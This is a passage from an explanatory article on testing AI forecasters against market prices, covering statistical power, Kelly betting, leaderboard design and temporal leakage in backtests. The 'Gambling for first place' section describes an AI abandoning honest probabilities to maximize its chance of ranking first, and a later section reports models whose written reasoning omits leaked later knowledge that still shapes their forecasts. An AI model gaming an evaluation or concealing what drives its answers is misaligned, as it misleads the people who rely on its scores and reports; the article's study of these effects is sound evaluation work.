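The advantage has a standard deviation of about 0.05 per question, 20 times its average of 0.0025. The standard error of an average falls with the square root of the number of questions, so the average advantage equals two standard errors after (2 × 0.05 / 0.0025)² = 1,600 independent questions. Even then, an AI whose true average advantage is exactly 0.0025 would have about a 50% chance of a measured advantage below two standard errors.

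Larger disagreements are easier to test. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov show that the standard deviation is 2|p − c|√(q(1 − q)), so it grows in proportion to the gap between forecast and price, while the expected advantage of a forecaster who is exactly right grows with the square of that gap. If the AI had forecast 60% instead of 55%, and 60% had been the true probability, the test would have needed only about 400 questions.

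Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that, for a forecaster that typically differs from the market price by 15 percentage points, about 350 questions give an 80% chance of detecting an average advantage of 0.02 with a one-sided test at the 5% level. Detecting an advantage of 0.01 takes about 1,400 questions. They also simulated 350 questions with three forecasters who had information the market price didn't reflect. All three scored better than the market, by 0.003 to 0.005, but none of these advantages was statistically distinguishable from zero.

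These numbers hold only if the questions are independent, and contracts on the same election are not. If 1,600 questions come in groups of 20, and the skill scores within each group have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the average is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times as large. Those 1,600 questions then provide only as much information as about 330 independent ones, and the AI in the example would need about 7,700. A tester can allow for this by treating each group as a single observation when calculating the standard error, but some links are hard to see in advance, because a war or a financial crisis can affect questions that seemed unrelated.

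### From scores to profits

A trader who knows more than the market still has to decide how much to bet. Staking everything on every favorable bet eventually leads to ruin, and very small stakes earn little from the advantage. The Kelly rule, which John Kelly proposed in 1956, sets the stake that maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. Wolfers and Zitzewitz's log-utility traders choose their stakes the same way.

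When the forecast p is above the price c, the rule is to spend (p − c)/(1 − c) of one's wealth on Yes. A trader with $1,000 who believes the chance is 55% when the price is 50 cents therefore spends $100 on 200 contracts. The trader ends up with $1,100 if the event happens and $900 if it doesn't.

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, show how this connects betting with scoring. Each bet multiplies the trader's wealth by p/c if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − c) if it doesn't. The logarithm of the multiplier is ln p − ln c in one case and ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − c) in the other, which is exactly how much better the forecast's logarithmic score is than the price's. So without fees or other frictions, a Kelly trader's wealth grows at an expected logarithmic rate equal to its expected log-score advantage over the market.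 In the example, this is

0.55 × ln(1.1) + 0.45 × ln(0.9) ≈ 0.005 per bet

After 100 independent bets, the trader's median wealth has grown by about 65%. But the trader still has about a 30% chance of having lost money, despite having the better forecast every time. Profits over a few dozen bets therefore don't test skill any faster than scores do.

The link also depends on betting the right amount. If the trader bets 20% of its wealth each time instead of 10%, the growth disappears. Betting 5% preserves about three quarters of the growth. Many traders deliberately bet less than the full Kelly amount, and Beygelzimer and colleagues show that betting half of it is the same as betting the full amount on the average of one's own forecast and the price, here 52.5%.

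Trading costs weaken the link further. If Yes costs 52 cents because of the spread (the gap between the buying and selling prices), the expected growth falls from 0.0050 to 0.0018 per bet. Adding a fee of 1.75 cents, about what Kalshi's old formula would have charged, reduces it to 0.0003. Together, the spread and fee remove about 94% of the expected growth, even though the AI's forecasts and its score against the 50-cent midpoint are unchanged.

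Stake limits also affect profit, whether an exchange imposes them or few contracts are on offer at a good price. Meister (2024), in *Application of the Kelly Criterion to Prediction Markets*, notes that the exchange keeps the full purchase price until the contract ends, so a trader who makes a good long-term bet may have no money left for a better one next week. Traders can also sell before settlement, so someone who buys at 50 cents and sells at 60 makes a profit even if the event never happens, perhaps by guessing what other traders would do.

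A forecaster that is less accurate than the market can also make money. If the true chance is 55%, the price is 50 cents and an AI forecasts 70%, its expected market-relative skill is 0.05² − 0.15² = −0.02. But buying one Yes contract on each such question earns 5 cents on average, because the AI is right that the price is too low. If it used its forecast to size its bets by the Kelly rule, it would stake 40% of its wealth each time and almost certainly lose nearly all of it in the long run.

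Hubáček and Šír (2020) argue in *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* that a model can be less accurate than the market overall and still be profitable, provided that its errors differ enough from the market's. This is possible because whoever sets the prices has to offer them on everything, while a trader can choose which ones to accept. They recommend training trading models to be less correlated with the market, even if this makes the predictions less accurate.

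Researchers disagree somewhat about whether testers should prefer scores or profits. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov favor scores because profits mix forecasting skill with timing, bet sizes and appetite for risk. Paleka and colleagues think the final test of a forecasting system should ideally be a live attempt to make money. Scores are more direct evidence of whether an AI's probabilities are better than the market's. Profits show whether the market's errors were large enough to exploit after costs.

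### Gambling for first place

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting their honest probabilities, but this doesn't maximize their chance of ranking first. Paleka and colleagues imagine an AI in September 2024 that has to forecast events in 2025, such as whether the US government will resume collecting student loan payments. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election in November. An honest forecaster estimates the probability of each event under a Republican and under a Democratic president, then averages the two, weighted by each party's chance of winning.

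To maximize its chance of finishing first, the AI should instead pick a winner and answer every question as though that result were certain. If the guess is right, the AI gains on dozens of questions and beats the honest forecasters. A wrong guess gives it a terrible score, but finishing last is no worse than finishing second when only first place gets a prize.

Paleka and colleagues also give a simpler example with coins. A hidden flip of a fair coin determines whether a long series of flips will land heads two thirds or one third of the time. One gambler always forecasts 2/3, another always forecasts 1/3, and an honest forecaster always forecasts 1/2. The gambler who guessed the hidden flip correctly gets an average logarithmic score of 0.64 per flip, the honest forecaster 0.69 and the other gambler 0.87, where lower is better. Before the hidden flip, the honest forecaster has the best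 expected score, because each gambler's is about 0.75. But if the series is long enough, one of the gamblers will almost certainly win.

The winner of a 2022 contest, whom Paleka and colleagues quote, admitted structuring answers "to maximize my probability of winning". Sempere and Lawsen simulated a contest of five questions with numerical answers, in which a perfect forecaster faced 30 rivals. The perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time with honest forecasts and 17.3% of the time when it distorted two of them. The benefit of distorting a single forecast shrank considerably once the contest had about ten questions. Adding questions reduces this benefit less when a single event, like an election, affects most of them.

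An AI can also win by gambling even if no one intends it to. If developers enter 50 models with different political leanings, the one whose leanings happen to match events may finish first, and its score will overstate its skill. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current models make such consistent bets, because their answers to related questions often contradict each other.

With enough contestants, someone can win by luck even if the contestants' errors are unrelated. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, considers 100 events that each have a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster always has a total squared error of 25. A contestant who randomly forecasts 40% or 60% for each event has an expected total of 26, with a standard deviation of 0.98, and so has about a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. In a simulation with more varied probabilities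 and 300 contestants, the winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate. The most accurate forecasters never won because they all made nearly the same forecasts and so got similar scores.

That result depends on the contest including some almost perfect forecasters, and on everyone making independent errors. When Aldous made all the contestants less accurate, the better ones became more likely to win. But the result is still a reason to be skeptical of a bot that tops a leaderboard of hundreds by a small margin.

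Changing the prize rule can restore honesty, but with drawbacks. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) proves that a rule for choosing a single winner can make honesty optimal only if it involves chance. It proposes a lottery for each event and, in one version, gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. But this version guarantees honesty only if information about one event doesn't help forecasters predict the others, which is false in the election example. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with a new forecast date for each, so that no single election can determine all the results.

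### When forecasters answer different questions

Comparing average Brier scores is only fair when everyone has answered the same questions, because otherwise a forecaster can improve its average by avoiding difficult ones. Sempere and Lawsen show that someone with an average Brier score of 0.09 should, to protect that average, skip every question with a true probability between 10% and 90%, even if they know that probability exactly. For example, the best possible forecast on a 50% question has an expected score of 0.25.

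Peer scores address this by comparing each forecaster with others who answered the same question, so a question that is hard for everyone has little effect on a forecaster's score. One version subtracts the other forecasters' average Brier score from the forecaster's own, so a negative result is good. Metaculus's Peer Score uses the same idea.

But copying the crowd earns more than zero on this kind of score. If three rivals forecast 20%, 50% and 80%, their average Brier score is 0.31 whatever the outcome. Someone who submits the average of their forecasts, 50%, scores 0.25 and beats them by 0.06 without knowing anything about the question. Peer scores also depend on how good the rivals are. Sempere and Lawsen describe a forecaster who creates fake accounts to make bad forecasts on the same questions, and a field full of weak bots would raise a forecaster's peer score in the same way without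 any cheating. A good peer score therefore does not by itself show that a forecaster can beat a market price.

Peer scores also leave forecasters some incentive to be selective about which questions they answer. If the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and a forecaster knows that it won't happen, a forecast of zero gains only 0.0025 over the crowd's. Someone who usually does better than that would lower their average by answering. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026) addresses this by having AI models choose a stake for each forecast. The payout is the stake times the model's advantage over a baseline set by the other models, minus a penalty proportional to the square of the stake. A model does best by giving its honest probability and staking in proportion to the advantage it expects, so it can stake nothing on questions where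 it expects no advantage.

Difficulty adjustment lets researchers compare forecasters who never answered the same questions. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain how ForecastBench does this. For questions generated from data series, such as inflation rates, a statistical model jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's accuracy. If forecasters A and B share no questions but each shares some with C, their results against C allow an indirect comparison. *An IRT forecasting model* takes a similar approach, based on methods test designers use to separate a student's ability from an exam's difficulty.

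These chains of comparison can be long. The superforecasters on ForecastBench made their forecasts in July 2024, and GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, answered none of the same questions. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison between them is "fully extrapolated through intermediate models". Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* raises the same objection, though the company sells superforecasters' services and so has a financial interest in the answer.

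ForecastBench's Tournament leaderboard measures the difficulty of questions taken from forecasting platforms by the Brier score of the market price. Dominus points out that this makes the adjusted score equal to the forecaster's skill relative to the market, with the sign reversed. The adjusted score fairly compares forecasters who answered different questions only if their advantage over the market doesn't depend on difficulty, but Dominus found that it does. When the market's Brier score was higher by 0.1, the average forecaster's was higher by only about 0.067, so forecasters look better against the market on harder questions. However, correcting for the mix of questions changed the superforecasters' advantage over the market only from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

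The adjustment also can't equalize how much a forecaster can gain on each question. Perfect foresight beats the base-rate forecast by less than 0.05 on events with a 5% chance, compared with 0.25 on coin tosses. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0 or 1, so an AI with excellent judgment about unlikely events may have an average score only slightly better than other forecasters'.

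Leaderboards can also mislead readers by how they present adjusted scores. ForecastBench converts its scores to the Brier Index, on which higher is better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* introduced this index. The conversion adds back the average difficulty of all resolved questions, which rises when harder questions resolve and lowers the index. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts and their measured advantage over the market had barely changed.

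## How the future leaks into backtests, and how to measure it

Researchers backtest because live evaluation takes months, and by then a newer model may be out. A backtest gives scores the same day, but they are valid only if the model has no information from after the date it is supposed to be forecasting from. Any such information that reaches the model is called temporal leakage, and it usually makes the model look like a better forecaster than it is. The safest questions are ones that resolved after the model's training cutoff, but Paleka and colleagues point out that there are fewer of these now, because developers release models sooner after their cutoffs and replace them sooner. The remaining questions can only test short-range forecasts. A fair comparison of several models needs questions from after the latest of their cutoffs, so even fewer are usable.

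### Questions that give away their answers

The way a tester chooses questions can reveal the answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A tester in 2025 might include it, since she died in 2022 and the answer is No. But a model that knows the test is in 2025 can rule out Yes without knowing anything about her health, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. If she were still alive, the question would still be open and the tester couldn't have used it.

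The same thing happens whenever a question can resolve early to only one answer. A dataset that Halawi and colleagues published in 2024 contains questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. One asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which could only have resolved that soon if the answer was Yes. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the dataset and at least 10% of PROPHET, a dataset from 2025. If a model would otherwise have answered 0.5 to these questions and instead got them all right, its average Brier score would improve by about 0.01 on the first dataset and 0.025 on PROPHET. Those amounts are similar to the advantages over the market that testers hope to detect. Testers can avoid the flaw by using a question only if they could have verified any possible answer to it by now.

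Questions written from later news can also reveal their own answers. To get more questions, some researchers give a language model a news article and ask it to write a question that the article answers. One such question, from the Daily Oracle dataset, asks whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this in October unless they already knew something. A model that recognizes the style can answer Yes because the question exists. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of Daily Oracle's questions are too specific in this way, though they call that judgment subjective.

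They also measured how much the wording of a question reveals about its answer. They trained a small language model from 2021, which predates all of the events, on the earlier questions in the dataset and tested it on the later ones, giving it only the text of each question. It was right on over 80% of yes/no questions, when guessing would have given 50%. The same kind of classifier was right on only 55% of questions from Metaculus and 59% from Manifold, which people wrote before the events.

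A backtest built from news also tends to lack some of the hardest questions. If a company shuts down early in 2025, reporters stop writing about it, so nobody generates a question about its revenue that autumn. A forecaster in 2024 could reasonably have been asked that question, and the correct answer, zero, would have surprised most people.

A cruder leak occurs when a question contains its own answer. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) note in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* that this was true of over 40% of the selected questions in another set generated from news, until the creators edited them.

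### Search results from the future

Most forecasting systems search the web, so a backtest has to hide pages published after the forecast date, usually with a search engine's date filter. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020. The first result was misdated and contained later information. The second was genuinely old, but it explained the Electoral College, which has little to do with "jan 6" unless one knows about the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. When they searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology appeared prominently, although few people outside the field had heard of it before COVID-19.

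These examples involve two different leaks. Some pages contain later information. Others are accurately dated, but today's search engine ranks them highly because of later events. A filter that inspects pages can catch the first kind of leak but not the second, because the page itself contains no later information.

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often the first kind occurs. For 393 resolved Metaculus questions, they limited Google results to pages dated before the question opened and collected about 100 pages per question. A language model graded each page. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained important later information, and for 41% at least one page gave the answer outright. On DuckDuckGo the figures were 81% and 55%.

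Many pages leaked because their owners kept updating them. A missile-tracking page from 2017, which the filter treated as old, listed launches up to 2023. Other pages had old articles but current sidebars, and one sidebar reported the missile launch that a question asked about. Some dates were wrong. One page supposedly last updated in 2020 mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. A page can also leak the answer by not mentioning an event. One question from 2021 asked whether the United States and Iran would go to war by 2024, and the search returned a CNN timeline of the conflict that ran to 2025 and listed no war.

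El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect of leakage by giving a model different sets of pages for 93 questions from 2025. Its Brier score was 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with only clean pages, and 0.108 with only strongly leaking pages, so nearly all the apparent benefit of searching on these questions came from leakage. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect in an ordinary backtest, because the researchers chose questions with at least one page that revealed the answer, and a real system would retrieve the leaking pages among dozens of others. The same model graded the pages for leakage and made the forecasts, so it may have flagged the pages that most influenced its own forecasts.

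Removing leaking pages can introduce another error. Suppose an article from before the forecast date predicted a merger would go through, and the newspaper later updated it to say the merger had failed. A filter will discard the updated article. But a forecaster at the time would have read the original and might have been misled by it, so the model faces an easier test than the forecaster. Paleka and colleagues warn that this can make a model look too good even when the filter works.

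### Knowledge from after the stated cutoff

A model can also know outcomes from its training. Testers usually rely on the developer's published training cutoff to rule this out, but developers publish that date to warn users about stale answers. It may apply only to the main body of training text, and people who rate the model's answers later in training may pass on newer information.

Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they asked when President Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, the model answered that it had no information about such a meeting. After they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. They don't treat this as proof that the model had information from after its stated cutoff, because newspapers in October had discussed a possible November meeting and the model could have guessed the date.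 But the test shows that a model's denial is poor evidence that it lacks the information. The instructions that a company adds to every conversation can also reveal later events. Anthropic's reportedly included the winner of the 2024 election, although Claude's stated cutoff was in the month of the vote.

A model's release date is a firmer limit than its training cutoff, since a model whose weights don't change can't learn about later events. But testers who use the release date lose several months of questions. Starting a few months after the cutoff is a compromise, though the choice of date matters less as the gap between cutoff and release narrows.

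Training a model on backtests creates another leak. If the model learns who won an election and then practices on a question about the winner's party primary, it no longer has to forecast the primary. Sorting the training questions by date prevents this, but then the model always knows what happened just before each question, so it practices only short-range forecasting.

### The human-level claims of 2024

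These problems cast doubt on several well-known 2024 claims that language models could forecast about as well as people. Halawi and colleagues reported that their system came close to the combined forecast of competitive forecasters. Hsieh, Fu and Chen put "human-level forecasting" in their title, and the Center for AI Safety called its report *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*. All three used search results filtered by date, the method that failed El Lahib and colleagues' audit. Halawi also publicly objected to the Center's report over GPT-4o's cutoff. Schoenegger and colleagues claimed that the combined forecasts of several models rivaled a human crowd's.

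None of this shows that the claims were false. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge they have no proof that fixing the flaws would have lowered the scores. Halawi and colleagues also guarded against memorized outcomes by using only events from after their models' cutoffs, though this doesn't prevent leaks through search. Separately from leakage, models could have copied human forecasts they found online. The 2024 results are best treated as untested, and models have since changed so much that we would learn little about current ones by rerunning the old tests.

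### Why comparing scores before and after the cutoff fails

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that comparing a model's performance on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff doesn't work as a check for memorized outcomes. The rationale for the check is that a model probably remembers the answers if it does much better on the earlier questions.

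Researchers took questions from ForecastBench and kept, for each of five leading models, only those that resolved at least 30 days after its training cutoff, so no model could have memorized the outcomes. They split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half and compared its advantage over the crowd's forecast in each. Four of the five models did significantly better relative to the crowd on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. The usual check for leakage would have wrongly flagged all four.

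The likely reason is that a model's training data legitimately contains more information about times near its cutoff. Text up to June includes the latest inflation figures and what central bankers said in May, so a model trained on it can make a good forecast about a July rate decision. By the following March, most of that information is out of date. Zhang and Stadie call this effect recency. Like leakage, it makes a model look better on older questions and depends on the cutoff date.

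The problem can't be solved by collecting more questions. Let g be the time from the training cutoff to a question's resolution, so that g is negative if the question resolved before the cutoff. Let x be anything else that indicates how hard the question is, such as the crowd's forecast. The model's average measured Brier score on such questions is m(x, g). Its honest score, which it would have earned without any leaked information, is m₀(x, g), and L(x, g) is the amount by which leakage improved it:

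m(x, g) = m₀(x, g) − L(x, g)

Zhang and Stadie assume only that leakage doesn't hurt on average before the cutoff (L ≥ 0 when g < 0) and that there is none afterward (L = 0 when g ≥ 0). The quantity that the tester wants is the average leakage on the earlier questions, which they call the inflation:

B = E[m₀(x, g) − m(x, g) | g < 0]

The backtest reveals m but not m₀. Before the cutoff, any honest score between m and 1, the worst possible Brier score, is consistent with the data. The theorem therefore states that B could be anything in the interval

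[0, E[1 − m(x, g) | g < 0]]

and that no amount of further backtest data narrows it. If a model's average Brier score before the cutoff is 0.15, the inflation could be anywhere from 0 to 0.85. More questions would establish the 0.15 more precisely but wouldn't show how much of it the model had earned.

An inflation of 0.85 is absurd because it would mean the honest model was almost always certain and wrong. A tester might reasonably also assume that the honest model does no worse than answering 0.5 every time. That narrows the range to between 0 and 0.10, which is still several times larger than the difference in score between a very good forecaster and a market price.

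The theorem also means that similar scores before and after the cutoff don't show that a backtest is free of leakage. The older questions may have been harder for the model, and leakage may have improved its scores on them enough to hide this.

### How much a partial memory is worth

A model rarely remembers an outcome perfectly. It may have seen a few articles that make one outcome feel more likely. Zhang and Stadie represent this by supposing that leaked information pulls the forecast part of the way toward the outcome. If h is the honest forecast, Y the outcome and w a number from 0 (no leakage) to 1 (complete memory), the model's forecast is

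P = (1 − w)h + wY

Subtracting Y from both sides gives

P − Y = (1 − w)(h − Y)

so leakage shrinks the error by a factor of 1 − w. The Brier score is the square of the error. If the honest score is b₀ = (h − Y)², the measured score is (1 − w)²b₀, and the saving is

b₀ − (1 − w)²b₀ = b₀·w(2 − w)

Suppose the model would forecast 0.3 without leakage, the event happens, and w is 0.5. The model then forecasts 0.65, which lowers its Brier score from 0.49 to 0.1225, a reduction of 0.3675. Perfect memory of the outcome (w = 1) would reduce the score by the full 0.49, so half of the pull produces 75% of the benefit. A pull of 0.3 produces 51%. This happens because the Brier score squares the error, so the first part of the pull lowers the score more than later parts of the same size.

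The formula also shows where leakage distorts scores most. If the model would have forecast 0.9 without leakage and the event happened, even perfect memory of the outcome improves the score by only 0.01. Almost all the benefit comes from surprises that the press covered widely, because the forecast without leakage would have scored badly and the model has coverage of the outcome to remember. The share of questions that leaked is therefore a poor measure of the harm.

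Market prices also score worst on surprises. Suppose a model's forecasts always equal the contract price when no information leaks, so its skill relative to the market is zero. If one question in 20 is like the example above, the model's measured skill rises to about 0.018, which is about the size of the superforecasters' advantage over the market on ForecastBench.

This model's main weakness is that it leaves out misleading leaks. An AI might have read many articles about a ceasefire but missed the few that reported its collapse. The leaked information would then pull its forecast away from the outcome. The two methods below do not depend on the formula, but where misleading leaks are common, they measure only the net effect of helpful and misleading leaks.

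### Two ways to measure leakage

Since the backtest alone can't separate leakage from recency, the tester needs something from outside it. Zhang and Stadie propose two options.

One method compares a model's accuracy on questions that resolved just before and just after its training cutoff. Without leakage, accuracy should decline gradually as the model's knowledge goes out of date, so it should change little between the week before the cutoff and the week after. But the model can have memorized outcomes only from before the cutoff, so leakage should make accuracy drop there. If the model's average Brier score is 0.14 just before the cutoff and 0.19 just after, the difference of 0.05 is an estimate of leakage near that date. Economists use the same method, called regression discontinuity, to study policies that apply only above some threshold, such as a minimum age.

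This requires the tester to know the cutoff to within about a month, and nothing else, such as the mix of questions, can change suddenly at the same date. The jump can be too small, because the press may still be writing about last month's events when the training data end, and because some questions are practically settled before they officially resolve. It also measures leakage only near the cutoff, and a model may remember an election from two years earlier much better than one from the previous week.

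The other option compares the model with a clean control, a second model whose training ended before any of the questions resolved. Suppose the suspect model's Brier score is 0.06 worse on questions after its cutoff than on those before it, and the control's is 0.04 worse on the same later questions. The control can't have memorized anything, so its 0.04 must reflect recency and the difficulty of the questions. The remaining 0.02 is the estimated leakage, and the tester adds it to the suspect model's Brier score on the earlier questions. This method is known as difference-in-differences:

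B = (change in the suspect model's score) − (change in the control's score)

The control doesn't have to be as accurate as the model being tested, because constant differences between them cancel out. But without leakage, the accuracy of both models would have to change in the same way with the timing of the questions. This condition is hard to meet because the control has an earlier cutoff, so its training data usually contains less about the period. If the control is too weak to benefit from recent information, the tested model's legitimate gains from that information look like leakage. When Zhang and Stadie deliberately used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, as the control for Qwen3.5, the estimated leakage rose to 0.055. With GPT-5, a better match, they found no significant leakage.

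### Testing the methods on planted leaks

To test whether these methods work, Zhang and Stadie created leakage themselves. They further trained two copies of one version of Qwen3.5 on the same 95 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The text included invented news reports about 988 forecasting questions. One copy's reports stated the outcomes, while the other's were matched on topic and length but left the outcomes out. Both copies therefore gained the same background knowledge, but only one learned any answers. The researchers randomly varied the number of reports per question from 0 to 64.

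On questions without any leaked reports, the two copies scored almost the same. A single report improved the informed copy's Brier score by about 0.01, 16 reports by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. With 64 reports, the improvement was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula b₀·w(2 − w) implies this pattern, but it overestimated the gain on the hardest questions, where the model made less use of what it had read.

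The researchers then looked for a jump at the pretend cutoff, as if they didn't know about the leak. They found a jump of 0.052 in the informed copy and 0.012 in the clean one, and no significant jump at an arbitrary date four months earlier. So the method found the leak and dated it correctly, but overestimated its size. The true average benefit was 0.024 per question, while the estimate is 0.040 even after subtracting the clean copy's jump.

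The excess arose because 83% of the planted reports described events that didn't happen, so the informed copy learned to lean toward No on everything. This bias did little harm to its scores before the cutoff but worsened them afterward, and the method counted that decline as part of the leak. Zhang and Stadie therefore describe a jump as the total effect of contamination, not as the amount by which a model's scores are too good.

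Tests on real models mostly found no significant leakage. Four leading models (DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5) showed no significant jump at their own cutoffs relative to models from other companies. In a separate test with a matched control, five models that had failed the simple before-and-after check showed no significant leakage either. To check the method, the researchers also applied it to dated programming problems, where earlier work had documented contamination. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed jumps on these problems only at their own cutoffs.

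These negative results are evidence only against large leaks. The forecasting tests could reliably detect leakage only if it was at least about 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the model. A leak of 0.03 would probably have gone unnoticed, yet it would be enough to make a model that forecasts worse than the market appear to beat it.

The one positive finding came from comparing GPT-5.5's backtest with forecasts that two related models had made live on ForecastBench, which showed a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff. The evidence is suggestive but not strong, because only 60 of the questions came from before the cutoff and the comparison with other companies' models showed a smaller, insignificant jump of 0.034.

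### Telling a model to forget

The easiest remedy is to tell a model to answer as if the date were earlier and to ignore what it knows about later events. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this with nine models in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. They told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023, and asked them 201 Metaculus questions that had resolved before every model's cutoff and about 275 that had resolved after all the cutoffs. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done about equally well on both groups.

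They still did better on the older questions, and the instruction closed only 48% of the gap. It closed 91% on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. This fits the idea that knowledge of heavily reported events, which testers most want to ask about, is the hardest to suppress.

Asking the models to reason step by step didn't solve the problem. Their written reasoning almost never mentioned later events, yet their forecasts were still too accurate. Models trained specifically to reason mentioned later events least, but their accuracy was the most inflated. Occasionally the reasoning did show the leak. For example, when asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100% and cited ratifications by the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments that took place after the date it was supposed to be imagining.

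The 48% is a rough figure because the experiment compares scores before and after the cutoff, a method that Zhang and Stadie showed to be unreliable. Li and colleagues did try to rule out other explanations. Early forecasts by Metaculus users were about equally accurate on both groups of questions, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243, so the later group wasn't much harder for people. They also found that two models each got sharply worse around their own cutoffs, GPT-5.1 in September 2024 and DeepSeek-V3.2 in January 2025.

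Li and colleagues also compared these two models on questions from the last three months of 2024, which only DeepSeek could have memorized. DeepSeek did better, with a Brier score of 0.136 against 0.204 for GPT-5.1, although GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions that neither could have seen. They attribute the difference to leakage, but DeepSeek's training also included more legitimate background on that autumn, which could explain part of it. The sharp changes at two separate cutoffs are harder to explain without leakage. Together, these results make it very likely that the instruction fails, but they don't establish by how much.

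### Checking the date of every claim

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) presents a stricter system, TimeSPEC, which checks the model's reasons one at a time. A model first searches for evidence, using a date filter, and writes a forecast with its reasons. A second step splits the reasons into separate factual claims and looks up when each one became public. If any claim is too recent, the model searches again and writes a new version, which goes through the same check. The final forecast comes from a prompt that contains only the question and the claims that passed.

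To measure leakage, the researchers estimated how much each claim contributed to the forecast, by rerunning the model with different subsets of the claims. They then calculated what share of the total contribution came from claims that were too recent. The table shows this share, with the Brier score in parentheses, for 1,942 questions that resolved before the models' cutoffs:

| Method | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi-K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
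| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Told to respect the date | 5.2% (0.195) | 2.7% (0.132) | 1.0% (0.161) |
| Date-filtered search | 13.1% (0.146) | 8.9% (0.122) | 4.7% (0.158) |
| Search with claim checks | 1.8% (0.161) | 1.0% (0.126) | 0.8% (0.161) |

Leakage was higher with date-filtered search alone than with no search. The claim checks removed 83% to 89% of the leakage and made the forecasts only slightly less accurate. Another 827 questions resolved after every model's cutoff, so the models couldn't have memorized the answers. On these questions, date-filtered search still produced leakage of 17% to 19%, which must all have come from the search results. The checks reduced it to between 3% and 4%.

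These figures cover only leakage that appears in the written reasons, and Li and colleagues found that leakage can affect a forecast even when the reasons show none. The model that writes TimeSPEC's final forecast sees only approved claims, but it still has everything it learned in training. The older questions come from a dataset published in 2022, so the models had probably been trained on much text about how those events turned out. Claude's Brier score hardly changed between methods, so either its memory of the events made little difference or the checks didn't remove its effect. Claim checks are therefore good evidence that a search is free of leakage, but weak evidence that the model's memory isn't improving the forecast.

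### Frozen collections of documents

Testers can avoid leaky search engines by letting the model search only documents saved before the forecast date. These copies can't contain later edits. *FutureSim* (2026), for example, moves an AI through a simulated calendar, gives it the news articles published up to each day, and disables web search.

The ranking of the documents can still leak information about the future. Wang and colleagues point out that one such benchmark, BTF-2, ranks saved pages using live Google results, so pages that later events made famous can appear first. Their own benchmark, FABench, ranks pages by matching words, using statistics only from documents saved before the forecast date.

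A frozen collection also limits the model to what somebody chose to save. FABench therefore combines an archive of about 20 million news pages with live web search, and uses a language model to screen each live page. The screening model is given neither the question nor the answer, and it rejects any page that contains later information or has an unclear date. A screener that is given the answer can distort the test. Wang and colleagues criticize *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) for this, because its filter was given the answer and removed a legitimate prediction about award nominations that turned out to be correct.

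Wang and colleagues compared the sources on 287 questions dated July 1, 2026. Eight models became more accurate when they had both the archive and web search, and the archive alone provided about four fifths of that improvement. This is good evidence that searching helps current models, because the archive can't contain later information. The web added most on technology, health and culture, where the decisive facts were often on company or regulator websites. Some of that extra gain could come from leakage that the screening missed, but probably not much. When the researchers had the screener examine 3,087 pages again with more effort, it found later information in only 14 that had passed the first time.

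Other studies that screened search results also report low leakage. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found the Brave search engine's date filter fairly reliable but still needed a second filter that read the pages. Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *OracleProto*, hid later pages with a date filter and a separate leak detector, and an audit found leakage in 1.37% of the results that remained. A model could see up to 20 results per question, so if leaks occurred independently, about a quarter of the forecasts that used all 20 would have included at least one leaked result.

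No collection of documents can remove what a model already knows, so all these benchmarks still need questions from after the training cutoff. Wang and colleagues argue that their models hadn't memorized the answers, since even the best model, without search, was only modestly more accurate than answering 0.5 every time. That rules out widespread memorization but not a faint memory of a few surprising events.

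### Models that stop at a date

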